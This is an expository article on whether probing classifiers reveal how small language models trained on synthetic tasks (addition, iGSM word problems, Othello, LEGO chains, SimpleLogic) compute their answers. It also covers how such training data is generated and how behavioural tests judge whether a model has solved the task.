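# Whether probing reveals what a model trained on synthetic tasks has learned to compute

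## What a probe is and what it can be asked to show

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. A researcher records a trained network's internal values on many inputs, then trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict a chosen fact about each input from those values. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the network's internal state contained that fact in a form the probe could use. Some researchers apply the method to small language models trained on artificial reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic, board games and generated word problems, to try to learn how the models reach their answers. A good probe score is weaker evidence of this than one might think.

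Suppose a small language model learns to add three numbers from lines such as 24 + 37 + 15 = 76, with each addend drawn at random from 0 to 99. Someone adding from left to right first gets the partial sum 61, which doesn't appear in the line, and then 76. Does the model also compute 61 before it outputs 76?

### From text to activations

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or, in this example, a whole number or sign. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which is the average of −log p(the token that came next). The three numbers in the addition lines are random, so no model can predict them, and calculation lowers the loss only on the answer after the equals sign. The loss contains no term for the partial sum, so a model that reached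 76 another way, say by adding the units column and carrying the one, could have just as low a loss.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose "heads" move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. A last step turns the final vector at each position into scores for the next token. The vectors computed at each layer and position during a run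 are the model's activations, or hidden state.

In this kind of model, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the token 37 is the first place where the addition model could hold 61. But an attention head can also copy 24 to that position without adding it to anything. Both addends are then in the same vector, and they stay there because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it.

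### Fitting the probe

Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a linear classifier to each layer of image classifiers and trained it to predict the same image classes as the network. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points, because the probes take readings without affecting the network.

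For the addition model the procedure runs as follows. The researcher freezes the model, so that its weights no longer change, and picks a layer and a token position, say the residual stream after layer 3 at the token 37. She runs the model on several thousand problems. For each she stores the activation vector h at that place and the label y, the true partial sum, which she gets by adding the first two numbers. There are 199 possible sums, from 0 to 198, and the probe gives each a probability by

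softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a matrix with one row of weights per possible sum, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the 199 scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b to minimise the average of −log p(y | h). This is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The probe is then tested on held-out problems, which need to be chosen carefully. Suppose 24 + 37 + 15 is among the probe's training problems and 24 + 37 + 80 is among its test problems. The activation at the token 37 is identical in both, because the third number comes later, so the probe can repeat a label it has memorised. The test set should contain only problems whose first two numbers form a pair that is new to the probe. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) took a similar precaution with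 English sentences, ensuring that the words that carried the probed property never occurred in both the training and the test data.

Repeating this for every layer and position gives a grid of accuracies. At the token 24, the best possible accuracy is 1%, because the second number could still be any of a hundred. Always guessing 99, the most common sum, does equally well. If accuracy at the token 37 jumps between two layers, the partial sum becomes available to a linear probe there. Alain and Bengio found a more gradual change in ResNet-50, an image network, where the probes' error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

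A layer can only pass on or lose the information it receives about the input. Alain and Bengio therefore conclude from that result that depth improves the form of the information, not its amount. Likewise, in the adder, the tokens 24 and 37 determine the partial sum before the first layer runs. A probe measures whether a simple classifier can extract information about the sum from one place in the model, not whether that information exists somewhere in it.

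A linear probe can only weigh and add the entries of h. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer, as in softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it can combine parts of the activation before it scores the labels. If the activation at 37 contains the two addends a and b and nothing else relevant, and a weighted sum can recover each addend, then a linear probe can compute the partial sum itself. It can give each candidate s the score 2s(a + b) − s², which is a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant for any fixed s, and which is highest when s = a + b. If the labels are instead "odd" and "even", a linear probe fails, even if the activation also marks whether each addend is odd. The sum is odd when exactly one addend is odd, and no weighted sum of two separate terms can express "exactly one", though a nonlinear probe can learn it.

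Researchers disagree about whether to prefer linear or nonlinear probes, and Davies and Khakzar (2024) set out the arguments in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Networks are nonlinear and may well store some properties in a nonlinear form, especially in their middle layers, and a linear probe would miss these. But an expressive probe with enough data can learn the labels regardless of what the model contains, and this concern has led to a literature on control experiments. The adder example suggests that linear probes are not entirely free of this problem.

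### Four claims that a good score invites

A linear probe at the token 37 might predict the correct partial sum for 97% of unseen pairs. Belinkov observes that researchers have taken such scores as signs of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these terms, and sometimes as evidence of how the model does its task. It helps to distinguish four claims.

One claim is that the partial sum can be decoded. The probe's score supports this directly if there is a baseline to compare it with, and 97% against a baseline of 1% is clearly good. But the sum could also be decoded from a model that had only copied 24 to the next number's position, because the probe could do the addition itself. A low score does not show that the sum is absent, since it may be present in a form that the chosen probe cannot use.

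Another claim is that training put the partial sum there. This can be tested by fitting the same probe to an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio did so with a small network for handwritten digits, random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Even if training is responsible, it may not have been training on the task being studied. Ravichander and colleagues trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in one version using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. For one architecture, a probe still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the same architecture was trained on the full data, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's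 accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

The claim that the model uses the partial sum is a stronger one. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and they scattered the letter c through the strings at random. A probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained a c, though the letter was irrelevant to the task. To show that the model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it in the representation and see how the output changes. If the model uses the partial sum, replacing the 61 in the activation with 70 should change the answer from 76 to 85. Belinkov regards the missing link between the probe and the model's own predictions as a main limitation of probing, and the early intervention studies he reviews had conflicting results on whether models use the properties that probes find.

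Most readers want to know whether the model computes its answer through the partial sum, adding 24 and 37 and then adding 15 to the result. Showing that the model uses the partial sum does not establish this. The model might take the tens digit of its answer from the 61 and get the units digit separately from 4, 7 and 5. Changing the 61 would then change the answer, even though the model was not adding from left to right. Davies and Khakzar make roughly this distinction, between asking which representations a model has learned and uses and asking which operations it performs on them. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) shows what an answer to the second question can look like. For a small addition model, it lists the intermediate values, such as digit sums and carries, next to the attention heads and MLPs that compute each one.

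A model that computes its answer by way of the partial sum must hold that sum in its activations in some form, but it could also hold the sum there without using it. Harding drew a related distinction in 2023. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) reports her view, a probe has found a representation of a property only if the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activations could in principle get the property wrong. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the last condition is included because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. If the adder answers 77 and the probe at 37 outputs 62, the sum may have gone wrong there. According to both papers, a theory of representation can do without this condition, but it draws attention to whether the model got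 the answer right, which probing studies easily overlook.

### Why researchers use synthetic tasks

Natural language is hard to label reliably. Ravichander and colleagues labelled the tense of sentences with a parser and some rules, and these labels matched the standard benchmark's only 89% of the time. They add that for most real datasets, nobody can say exactly which abilities the task requires. The adder avoids both difficulties because the researcher knows the correct partial sum for every input, can generate any number of labelled problems, and can write down in advance what each method of solving them would have to hold in memory at each step.

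In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained recurrent networks on bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). Recurrent networks are an older design that reads its input one token at a time into a single hidden state. A "recursive" strategy works out each bracket and stores the outer results for later. A "cumulative" strategy keeps a running total of the whole expression. After the 3, the recursive strategy should hold −1 (2 − 3) and the cumulative strategy should hold 6 (5 − 2 + 3). They fitted linear probes for both sets of values to their best gated network. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' output correlated with the cumulative values at 0.95 and with the recursive values at 0.52.

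A comparison of this sort is stronger evidence than one high score, because a rival hypothesis had the same chance to succeed, but it is still a decoding result. Hupkes and colleagues went on to say that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy. That is a claim of the last of the four kinds, and they had not altered the hidden state to see what happened. They also report that the fit was poor for expressions that nest to the right. Even with synthetic tasks, the researcher must choose beforehand which property to probe for, a limit that Belinkov lists. For example, someone who probes the adder only for 61 will not find out that it adds by columns.

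### The claim under test

So far we have assumed that the adder can add. Suppose a second model of the same design has learned little more than the rough size of the answer. For 24 + 37 + 15 it gives 71 or 79, and it is exactly right on only one problem in twenty. The probe at the token 37 may score 97% on this model too, since the copied addends would be enough for that. The partial sum can still be decoded, but the claim that the model solves the problem by adding from left to right would be false, because the model usually gets the answer wrong.

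A researcher can infer how a model solves a task only if the model does solve it, which means answering held-out problems correctly to a stated standard. A low training loss is not enough. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) warns that even a good test score does not imply that the learned solution is adequate.

Hupkes and colleagues followed this principle without stating it. They left three of their twenty simple recurrent networks out of their performance averages because those three had not learned the structure of the expressions, and they analysed the internal workings of only the best-performing models. The principle still allows probing a model that fails, since a probe may help to locate the fault. Alain and Bengio recommended their probes for diagnosis, and in one very deep network they found that a shortcut connection had left the first half of the layers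 unused. The principle is harder to apply to a model that partly succeeds. If an adder reliably computes 61 but then makes mistakes when adding 15, it has failed the task, but there may still be a true account of how it computes 61.

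## How synthetic reasoning data is generated

A few lines of code can generate the adder's training data by drawing three numbers, adding them and printing the line. Longer reasoning tasks take more design work, because whoever writes the generator also decides, often without meaning to, which methods will produce right answers. A researcher who wants to probe for an intermediate result can label it only if the generator records it. Even then, the model may never learn to compute that result if an easier method gives the same answer.

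### iGSM, step by step

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built iGSM, one of the more elaborate generators. It imitates GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems in which a few quantities depend on one another. The "i" stands for "infinite", since the program can keep producing problems for as long as it runs.

Ye and colleagues prepared four hierarchies of four layers each, with about 100 items per layer. The layers of one hierarchy are School, Classroom, Backpack and Stationery. For each problem, the program picks one hierarchy, two to four neighbouring layers of it, and two to four items in each layer. It then links items in adjacent layers at random to form the "structure graph". A link between Film Studio and Messenger Backpack adds the quantity "messenger backpacks in each film studio" to the problem. Each such quantity is an instance parameter. Totals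 over a category, such as all the backpacks in a school, are abstract parameters. The problem text doesn't define them because they follow from the instance parameters.

The program next creates the "dependency graph", which fixes what each quantity depends on. An instance parameter can depend on up to four things, one of which may be a random number from 0 to 22. The graph has no loops, so the quantities can always be computed in some order. The program builds this order backwards. It picks the quantity to be solved for, then puts other quantities in front of it one at a time, each of which must feed into something already on the list. If it can't continue, it adds a dependency or starts again. It then adds more dependencies until the solution takes exactly the intended number of operations.

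Finally, the program adds quantities that the answer does not need. If these could always depend on anything already in the graph, most of them would come late in the order of computation, and their position would reveal that they are irrelevant. So about half the time, the program lets a new quantity depend only on a random number or on other irrelevant quantities, which can put it early in the order.

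The program writes one sentence for each instance parameter, always to the same pattern, for example "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13." It shuffles the sentences and puts a question at the end or the beginning. The paper's easy example has six sentences, which amount to these equations:

- film studios at Riverview High = 5 × (backpacks per film studio + school daypacks per dance studio)
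- school daypacks per film studio = 12 + messenger backpacks per film studio + film studios at Central High
- film studios at Central High = school daypacks per dance studio + messenger backpacks per film studio
- dance studios at Riverview High = backpacks per film studio + messenger backpacks per film studio + school daypacks per film studio + backpacks at Central High
- school daypacks per dance studio = 17
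- messenger backpacks per film studio = 13

The question is how many backpacks Central High has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. Central High has 17 + 13 = 30 film studios, which becomes 7. Each film studio has 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 school daypacks, which becomes 9.

No sentence in the problem gives the next step. School daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, so each film studio holds 9 + 13 = 22 backpacks. Central High has 7 film studios and no other classrooms, so it has 7 × 22 = 154 backpacks, which leaves a remainder of 16. The two sentences about Riverview High are not needed for this calculation.

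The program also writes out the solution, computing each quantity before using it. The solution includes only the quantities needed for the answer. Each gets a random letter as its name, and each calculation combines at most two numbers. The easy example takes seven operations, counting the two plain assignments. The model trains on the problem and solution together, so it learns to write the steps before the answer.

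### Difficulty, variety and the test set

Limits on the number of instance parameters and operations set the difficulty. Problems in the iGSM-med training data have at most 20 instance parameters and 15 operations, and those in iGSM-hard have at most 28 and 21. The program generates short problems more often than long ones, because Ye and colleagues found that this helps the model learn. For out-of-distribution tests, they use problems with 20 to 23 operations for the medium set and 28 to 32 for the hard set. They also take finished problems and ask about a different quantity. The program builds each problem around its original question, so the new question changes which quantities matter and produces problems of a kind that is rare in training.

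To keep the test problems separate, the researchers reduce each solution to a template. They replace every number with 0, rename the letters in order of appearance, and replace each quantity's name with its type (instance or abstract). A hash function turns the template into an effectively random whole number. If dividing that number by 23 leaves a remainder below 17, the problem can be used for training. Otherwise, it can be used for testing. No test problem can then share a template with a training problem. A similar precaution was needed for the adder's pairs of addends.

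Ye and colleagues estimate that there are at least 7 billion templates for problems with 15 operations and at least 90 trillion for those with 21. They used the birthday paradox, which relates the number of possibilities to how soon random draws begin to repeat. Their main model has roughly 100 million parameters. On the medium set, it trained for 100,000 steps, each on 512 new sequences of 768 tokens, for a total of about 51 million sequences. Even with several problems in each sequence, training covers only a small part of the possible templates, so the model's accuracy of about 99% on new problems of familiar length is very unlikely to come from stored solutions. It could still come from rules of thumb that work on most templates.

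### Three smaller designs

In board games, intermediate values can be computed from the moves and the rules. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and every move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A program plays random legal moves and records only the square chosen each time, so a game is a list of up to 60 squares. The model is trained to predict the next square. From the list, a researcher can work out whether each square is empty, black or white after every move, which gives 64 labels per move that are not in the game record.

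In random games, the only useful guide to the next move is which moves are legal, and that depends on the board. In games between people, popular openings and good strategy also help. Whether a square is occupied is easier to predict than its colour. Apart from the four centre squares, which start full, a square is occupied exactly when it has already appeared in the move list, so a probe could learn to detect occupied squares from a model that only remembers the list. Predicting colours also requires the model or the probe to keep track of flips.

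Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, used chains of signed variables. LEGO stands for "learning equality and group operations". A typical input is

a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e

and the model has to give the value of every variable. The clauses come in random order, so following the chain means jumping around: a is 1, b is −1, e and f are −1, d is 1 and c is 1. With ten or more clauses there are over a billion valid inputs.

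This variety does not prevent a shortcut. The last variable in the chain, here c, is the only one that appears once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd. There are two minus signs, so c is 1, and a model can find this without working out b, e, f or d. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on chains of twelve variables, and the models learned the last variable earlier than almost all the others. The researchers suggest that the models were perhaps counting minus signs. In another experiment, they trained models on only the first five variables and the last one. These models did much worse on the variables in between than models whose training made the shortcut useless.

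The original LEGO task includes every variable in the loss, so training directly rewards the intermediate values, which makes the task a poor test of whether a model works them out unprompted. Asking only for the last variable removes that reward, but the shortcut then solves the whole task. Researchers still use LEGO. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) defines it as a formal language in which "answer clauses" write out the variables' values in sequence. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses it to study how shortcuts affect later learning.

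Counting works because signs can be multiplied in any order. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues therefore also defined a version based on the six ways of rearranging three objects, a structure called D3 when it describes the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. If three cards start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then moving the front card to the back gives ACB. Reversing the two steps gives CBA. A task might list six rearrangements and ask for their combined effect. A model that only counts how often each kind occurs cannot solve it, since the same counts can lead to different answers.

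Counting swaps still helps a little. Of the six rearrangements, three swap two cards, two shift all the cards round, and one leaves them in place. An odd number of swaps always results in a swap, while an even number results in a shift or no change. A model that counts swaps can therefore rule out three of the six answers, which raises its accuracy from 17% to 33%.

A model could also memorise the answers. A step-by-step method needs only a table of 6 × 6 = 36 entries, which gives the combined effect of any two rearrangements, and uses it five times for a list of six. Memorising the answer to every list of six takes a table of 6⁶ = 46,656 entries, which a small transformer can store. For lists of twelve, the table would need over two billion entries, so longer lists are the better protection against memorisation.

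Even when the order of the rearrangements matters, a model doesn't have to work through them from left to right. It could combine the first and second, the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth in parallel, then join the three results in order. This method is correct, but it never computes the combined effect of the first three rearrangements, which a probe for running results is meant to detect.

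### Targets that a probe could compute by itself

So if a researcher plans to probe the model later, the generator should record the intermediate values, leave the model no easier route to the answer, and be able to produce too many different problems for the model to memorise. The target variable should also be hard to work out from the input, which is easier to overlook. Otherwise the probe may compute the variable itself, as it could for the adder.

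Arithmetic modulo 23 gives some protection against a linear probe computing the answer itself. Suppose that an activation holds two numbers a and b separately, each from 0 to 22, and that a linear probe has to predict their sum modulo 23. The probe's score for each candidate answer is one term that depends on a plus one term that depends on b. The total score of the correct answers over all 529 pairs includes each combination of a value of a and a candidate answer exactly once, and likewise for b. The same is true of the total for answers that are one too high, so the two totals are equal. If the correct answer scored higher on every pair, its total would be higher, so the probe must fail on some pairs.

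An ordinary linear calculation still works for the 276 pairs (52%) whose sum is below 23. Accuracy near 100% would therefore indicate that the model had combined the numbers itself, but accuracy of 50% would not. The same argument applies to D3 and to any other task whose steps combine elements of a group. Ye and colleagues give a different reason for their choice, which is to avoid errors with large numbers.

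Another weakness of most intermediate values in iGSM as probe targets is that the solution states them. Once the model has written that Central High has 7 film studios, a probe may only be recovering the 7 from the text. Whether the answer needs a given quantity is a better target, because the text has not yet stated this at the end of the question.

Counting mentions can partly predict even this target. In the easy example, every instance parameter that the answer needs appears in at least two sentences, while the two that it does not need appear in one sentence each, so counting would separate them without tracing any dependencies. The rule fails in the paper's hard example, where the solution uses 15 of the 26 sentences. The amount of cheese at a Trader Joe's store appears in three sentences there but has no bearing on the answer. Anyone who probes for this property should measure the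 counting rule's accuracy over thousands of problems and use it as a baseline.

### Clues that nobody put there

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied how such clues arise. Each problem in their set, SimpleLogic, consists of facts about a person called Alice, if-then rules and a question. For example, a problem might state that Alice is smart and that smart people are evil, then ask whether Alice is evil. The adjectives carry no meaning. Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules, and solving it takes up to six steps of reasoning. The researchers set the weights of BERT, a transformer from 2018, by hand so that it solved every SimpleLogic problem, which shows that a trained BERT's failures are not due to a lack of capacity.

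Zhang, Li and colleagues needed random problems to train a model, and how they sampled them turned out to matter. If every possible problem is equally likely, more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so they tried two other methods. "Rule-priority" sampling chooses the number of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then works out the answer. "Label-priority" sampling first decides which adjectives are true and then looks for facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every problem in the set. They trained one model on each kind of data and tested both models on both kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of reasoning steps.

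| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The rules of logic are the same in all four rows, so a model that had learned them would do well in each. Training on a mixture of both kinds did not solve the problem. When the researchers changed label-priority sampling slightly, so that a statement tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems dropped to 55.2%.

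One of the clues is the number of rules. An extra rule can make a statement provable but can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" in problems with more rules. In the rule-priority data, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This correlation follows from logic, not from careless sampling, and the authors argue that it will appear in any dataset that isn't deliberately built to prevent it.

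Discarding problems until true and false answers are equally common can stop a feature from predicting the answer, but the generator then has to produce more problems. If a share p of the problems with the feature are true, an even split keeps only 2(1 − p) of them, so the generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. Zhang, Li and colleagues calculated this for combinations of features. Of problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so balancing them takes 5.5 times as many problems. Adding a narrow range of average rule length raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20, and also requiring exactly 58 rules raises them to 99.1% and 56. These calculations cover only features that someone has already identified.

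They did balance the number of rules, for problems with up to 80 rules. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model. The original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% on ordinary rule-priority data to 88.3% on the balanced version. They say this drop can only mean that the model was using the number of rules. That is a little too strong, because the model trained on balanced data also did worse on the balanced test than on the ordinary one (94.4% against 97.0%), so the balanced problems seem to be somewhat harder. The rest of the drop does suggest that the original model was using the number of rules.

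Researchers probing such a model can't use held-out problems from the same sampler to tell whether it reasons or has only learned the sampler's statistical patterns. Sampling the same problems in a second way can show the difference and takes little extra work. Asking a new question about a finished problem, as was done with iGSM, is a similar test on a smaller scale.

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) presents PITA, a set of over 23 million statements in propositional logic. Each comes with a proof, or a demonstration that the statement is false, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The paper measures the variety of these statements by depth and breadth. The depth of a task is the number of distinct proof states on the way to the verdict, including dead ends. Its breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, counting statements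 that differ only in their variable names as one. Four families of statements cover different combinations of depth and breadth, from the whole of propositional logic, which is the broadest, to versions of the pigeonhole principle, which have the longest proofs.

Tong and colleagues trained models on the shorter proofs in each family and tested them on longer ones. Models that wrote out a proof first did better on the broad families than models that answered directly, but worse on the pigeonhole family, by as much as 50 percentage points. The proportion of true statements can differ between the shorter and longer proofs. On some families, a model that guessed "true" as often as it was correct in training would score well below 50%, so the researchers calculated a separate chance level for each family.

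PITA gives a probing study more checkable intermediate states than any of the older designs. But Tong and colleagues started from models already trained on large amounts of text and code, so what a probe finds may come from that earlier training.

### Does it matter that the problems are nonsense?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to iGSM within days of its publication. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) calls iGSM's problems gibberish and its claim to diversity the reverse of the truth, because every sentence follows one pattern. Seven billion templates for 15 operations amount to only a few choices per operation (Davis says 3.9, though the fifteenth root of 7 billion is closer to 4.5). By comparison, he estimates that there are more than 10⁵⁰ meaningful English sentences of 15 words.

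He is right about the language. But the number of templates matters for judging whether a model of a given size could have memorised the solutions, and billions are enough for that.

Davis also objects to arithmetic modulo 23. It leaves only 529 possible cases each of addition, subtraction and multiplication to learn. It also means that seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies between them, and that comparisons of size stop making sense. He proposes to give every quantity a small, plausible value first and then write sentences that fit, so that ordinary arithmetic works. This would make the problems more natural, but it would complicate probing, because a linear probe can add ordinary numbers by itself, as the adder showed. Choosing the values before the sentences is also much like label-priority sampling, so it could introduce clues of its own, such as the fact that every answer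 is small.

Ye and colleagues argue that only artificial data gives them enough control over what a model is trained on. Nobody knows how many math problems were in an existing model's training data, or whether GSM8K was among them. GSM8K has only 7,500 training problems, too few to train a model from scratch, and variations written by a larger model may stay close to the same few thousand solution templates. With iGSM, the researchers know everything in the model's training data. They say they do not want to overstate how far their findings apply to large commercial models.

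Davis expected this defence. He asks why an idealised setting needs words at all, since a set of equations modulo 23 would do the same job, and says he would not have written his critique if the paper had described itself in those terms. Plain equations would, however, leave out the hidden categories that the model has to learn. To count Central High's backpacks, for example, it has to know that daypacks and messenger bags both belong to that category. No single problem states this, so the model can only learn it over many problems. A generator could build the same kind of category out of meaningless symbols, so Davis is right that the English is dispensable. His criticism is a strong reason not to draw conclusions from iGSM about how models handle real word problems, but it does not affect the labels a probe needs, because the program still records the correct value of every quantity and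 whether the answer depends on it.

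## Behavioural tests of whether the model has solved its task

A generator supplies the right answer to every problem, but researchers use several measures of whether a model has solved the task, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Training loss and next-token accuracy

A model's average loss is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest possible value. Each line of the adder's data has seven tokens, and each of the three random addends adds ln 100 = 4.6 to the loss on average, even for the best model. A perfect adder therefore has an average loss of 3 × 4.6 / 7 = 1.97 per token. A model that only narrows the answer down to twenty equally likely numbers has an additional loss of ln 20 = 3.0 on the last token, which raises its average to 2.40. This is only about a fifth higher than the perfect adder's loss, yet the model gets nineteen answers in twenty wrong.

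A model with lower loss can also make more illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on records of chess games, some to predict the next token and others to spread their probability over all the legal moves. On games from Lichess, an online chess site, the next-token model reached a perplexity of 2.16 and the legal-moves model 5.92. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. But the legal-moves model chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time, against 0.15% for the next-token model. A model can lower its loss by predicting people's habits, which doesn't make the moves it chooses any more legal.

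Counting illegal moves is a more direct test. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used it on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. At every turn of games held back from training, they checked whether the model's most probable next move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million random games, and 5.17% of the time after training on about 110,000 championship games. An untrained network of the same design chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time, so chance gives a legal move on about 7% of turns.

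To test whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another version on data that excluded all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was only 0.02%. It had seen none of the test sequences in training, so it can't have been repeating memorised games, although different sequences can lead to the same board.

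An error rate per move makes a model look more reliable than it is over a whole game. The next-token chess model trained on 10 million random games chose an illegal move 0.14% of the time on ordinary test games. These games last 97 moves on average, so if errors were independent, about 13% of games would contain an illegal move. When Balogh and Jelasity gave this model a short opening and let it play both sides, it broke a rule in 26.3% of the games.

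### Final answers, solution steps and longer problems

For iGSM, the model has to write a whole solution. Ye and colleagues mainly used a 12-layer version of GPT-2, a 2019 transformer design, with rotary embeddings. These embeddings mark a token's position by rotating the vectors that attention heads compare.

The simplest test is whether the model's final answer is correct. Its accuracy should be compared with the score for always giving the most common answer, because some answers are more common than others. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so a random guess is right one time in 23, or 4.3%. But the product of two independent random numbers from 0 to 22 is 0 in 45 of 529 cases, or 8.5%, because 23 is prime, so the product is 0 only if at least one of the numbers is 0. In a side experiment with arithmetic modulo 5, Ye and colleagues found that always answering 0 scored about 32%, well above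 the 20% expected from random guessing.

A wrong solution can also reach the right answer. For instance, a mistake in a value doesn't change the answer if a later step multiplies that value by 0. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote a parser that checks every calculation in the solution and whether each step uses the quantities it should. A solution counts as correct only if every step passes. They could do this because all the solutions follow one fixed format. The table gives the percentages of fully correct solutions, each measured on 4,096 problems. These percentages are slightly high because each is the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating text.

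| Training data | Longest problems in training | Longer problems | Longest problems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM-med | 99.3 (15 operations) | 92.0 (20 operations) | 77.9 (23 operations) |
| iGSM-hard | 99.5 (21 operations) | 96.0 (28 operations) | 84.3 (32 operations) |

Only a little of the decline is explained by longer solutions having more steps where an error can occur. If the risk of error per operation were the same as in the 15-operation problems, accuracy at 23 operations would be 0.993^(23/15), or 98.9%. The actual accuracy of 77.9% implies a risk per operation about 23 times as high. The model has clearly learned something that carries over to longer problems, as Ye and colleagues say, but the model is much less reliable on them. An account of how it solves 15-operation problems may not hold for those with 23.

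Averages over problems of different lengths can hide a similar decline within the training range. A wide four-layer model, with about twice as many parameters as the 12-layer one, solved 97.0% of iGSM-hard problems with up to 21 operations, but only 71.7% of those with exactly 21. The average was high because short problems outnumber long ones.

The solutions also contain almost no unnecessary steps. A model could reach the right answer by computing every quantity as soon as its inputs were known, whether or not the question needed it. On ordinary iGSM-med problems, however, the average number of unnecessary operations per correct solution rounded to 0.00 at every length, including lengths beyond the training range. Ye and colleagues infer that the model works out which quantities it needs before it starts writing. The solutions rule out computing everything, but they don't show when the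 model chooses what to compute, because it could also pick needed quantities one at a time as it writes. When the researchers asked a new question about a finished problem, the average rose to as much as 0.21 on the medium set and 0.66 on the hard set. The model may depend partly on regularities in how the generator builds a problem around its original question.

### Merging and separating histories

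Testing a model's next-token predictions can miss information that matters only several tokens later. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied this for tasks that can be described by a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with fixed rules for how each token changes the state. They prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if its next-token predictions are exactly right after every sequence, but a model that is nearly always right may have recovered none of it.

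Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the players have done. If the board has 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of all boards have no full column, and every move on them is legal. The model would therefore pass almost any next-move test without holding any information about the board.

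Suppose two boards are almost empty except for column 3, which has one free square on board A and two on board B. Every column is open on both boards, so testing only the next move can't show whether a model distinguishes them. But playing column 3 twice is legal on B and illegal on A. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that a continuation that distinguishes the two exists for any pair of different states in an automaton with no redundant states.

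Vafa and colleagues base two tests on this theorem. Their distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and lists the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. It measures the share of these that the model also allows after only that one history (recall), and the share of the model's own distinctions that are real (precision). The 1/7 model allows every continuation on both boards, including "3, 3", so its recall is zero.

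Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as "1, 2" and "2, 1" in this game, and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The 1/7 model passes perfectly because it treats all histories alike, so the test is not enough by itself.

A trained model gives almost every token some probability, so the researchers count a token as allowed if its probability is above 1%. In the compression test, they sample 30 continuations of one of two histories and check whether the model also allows them after the other. A single mismatch counts as a failure.

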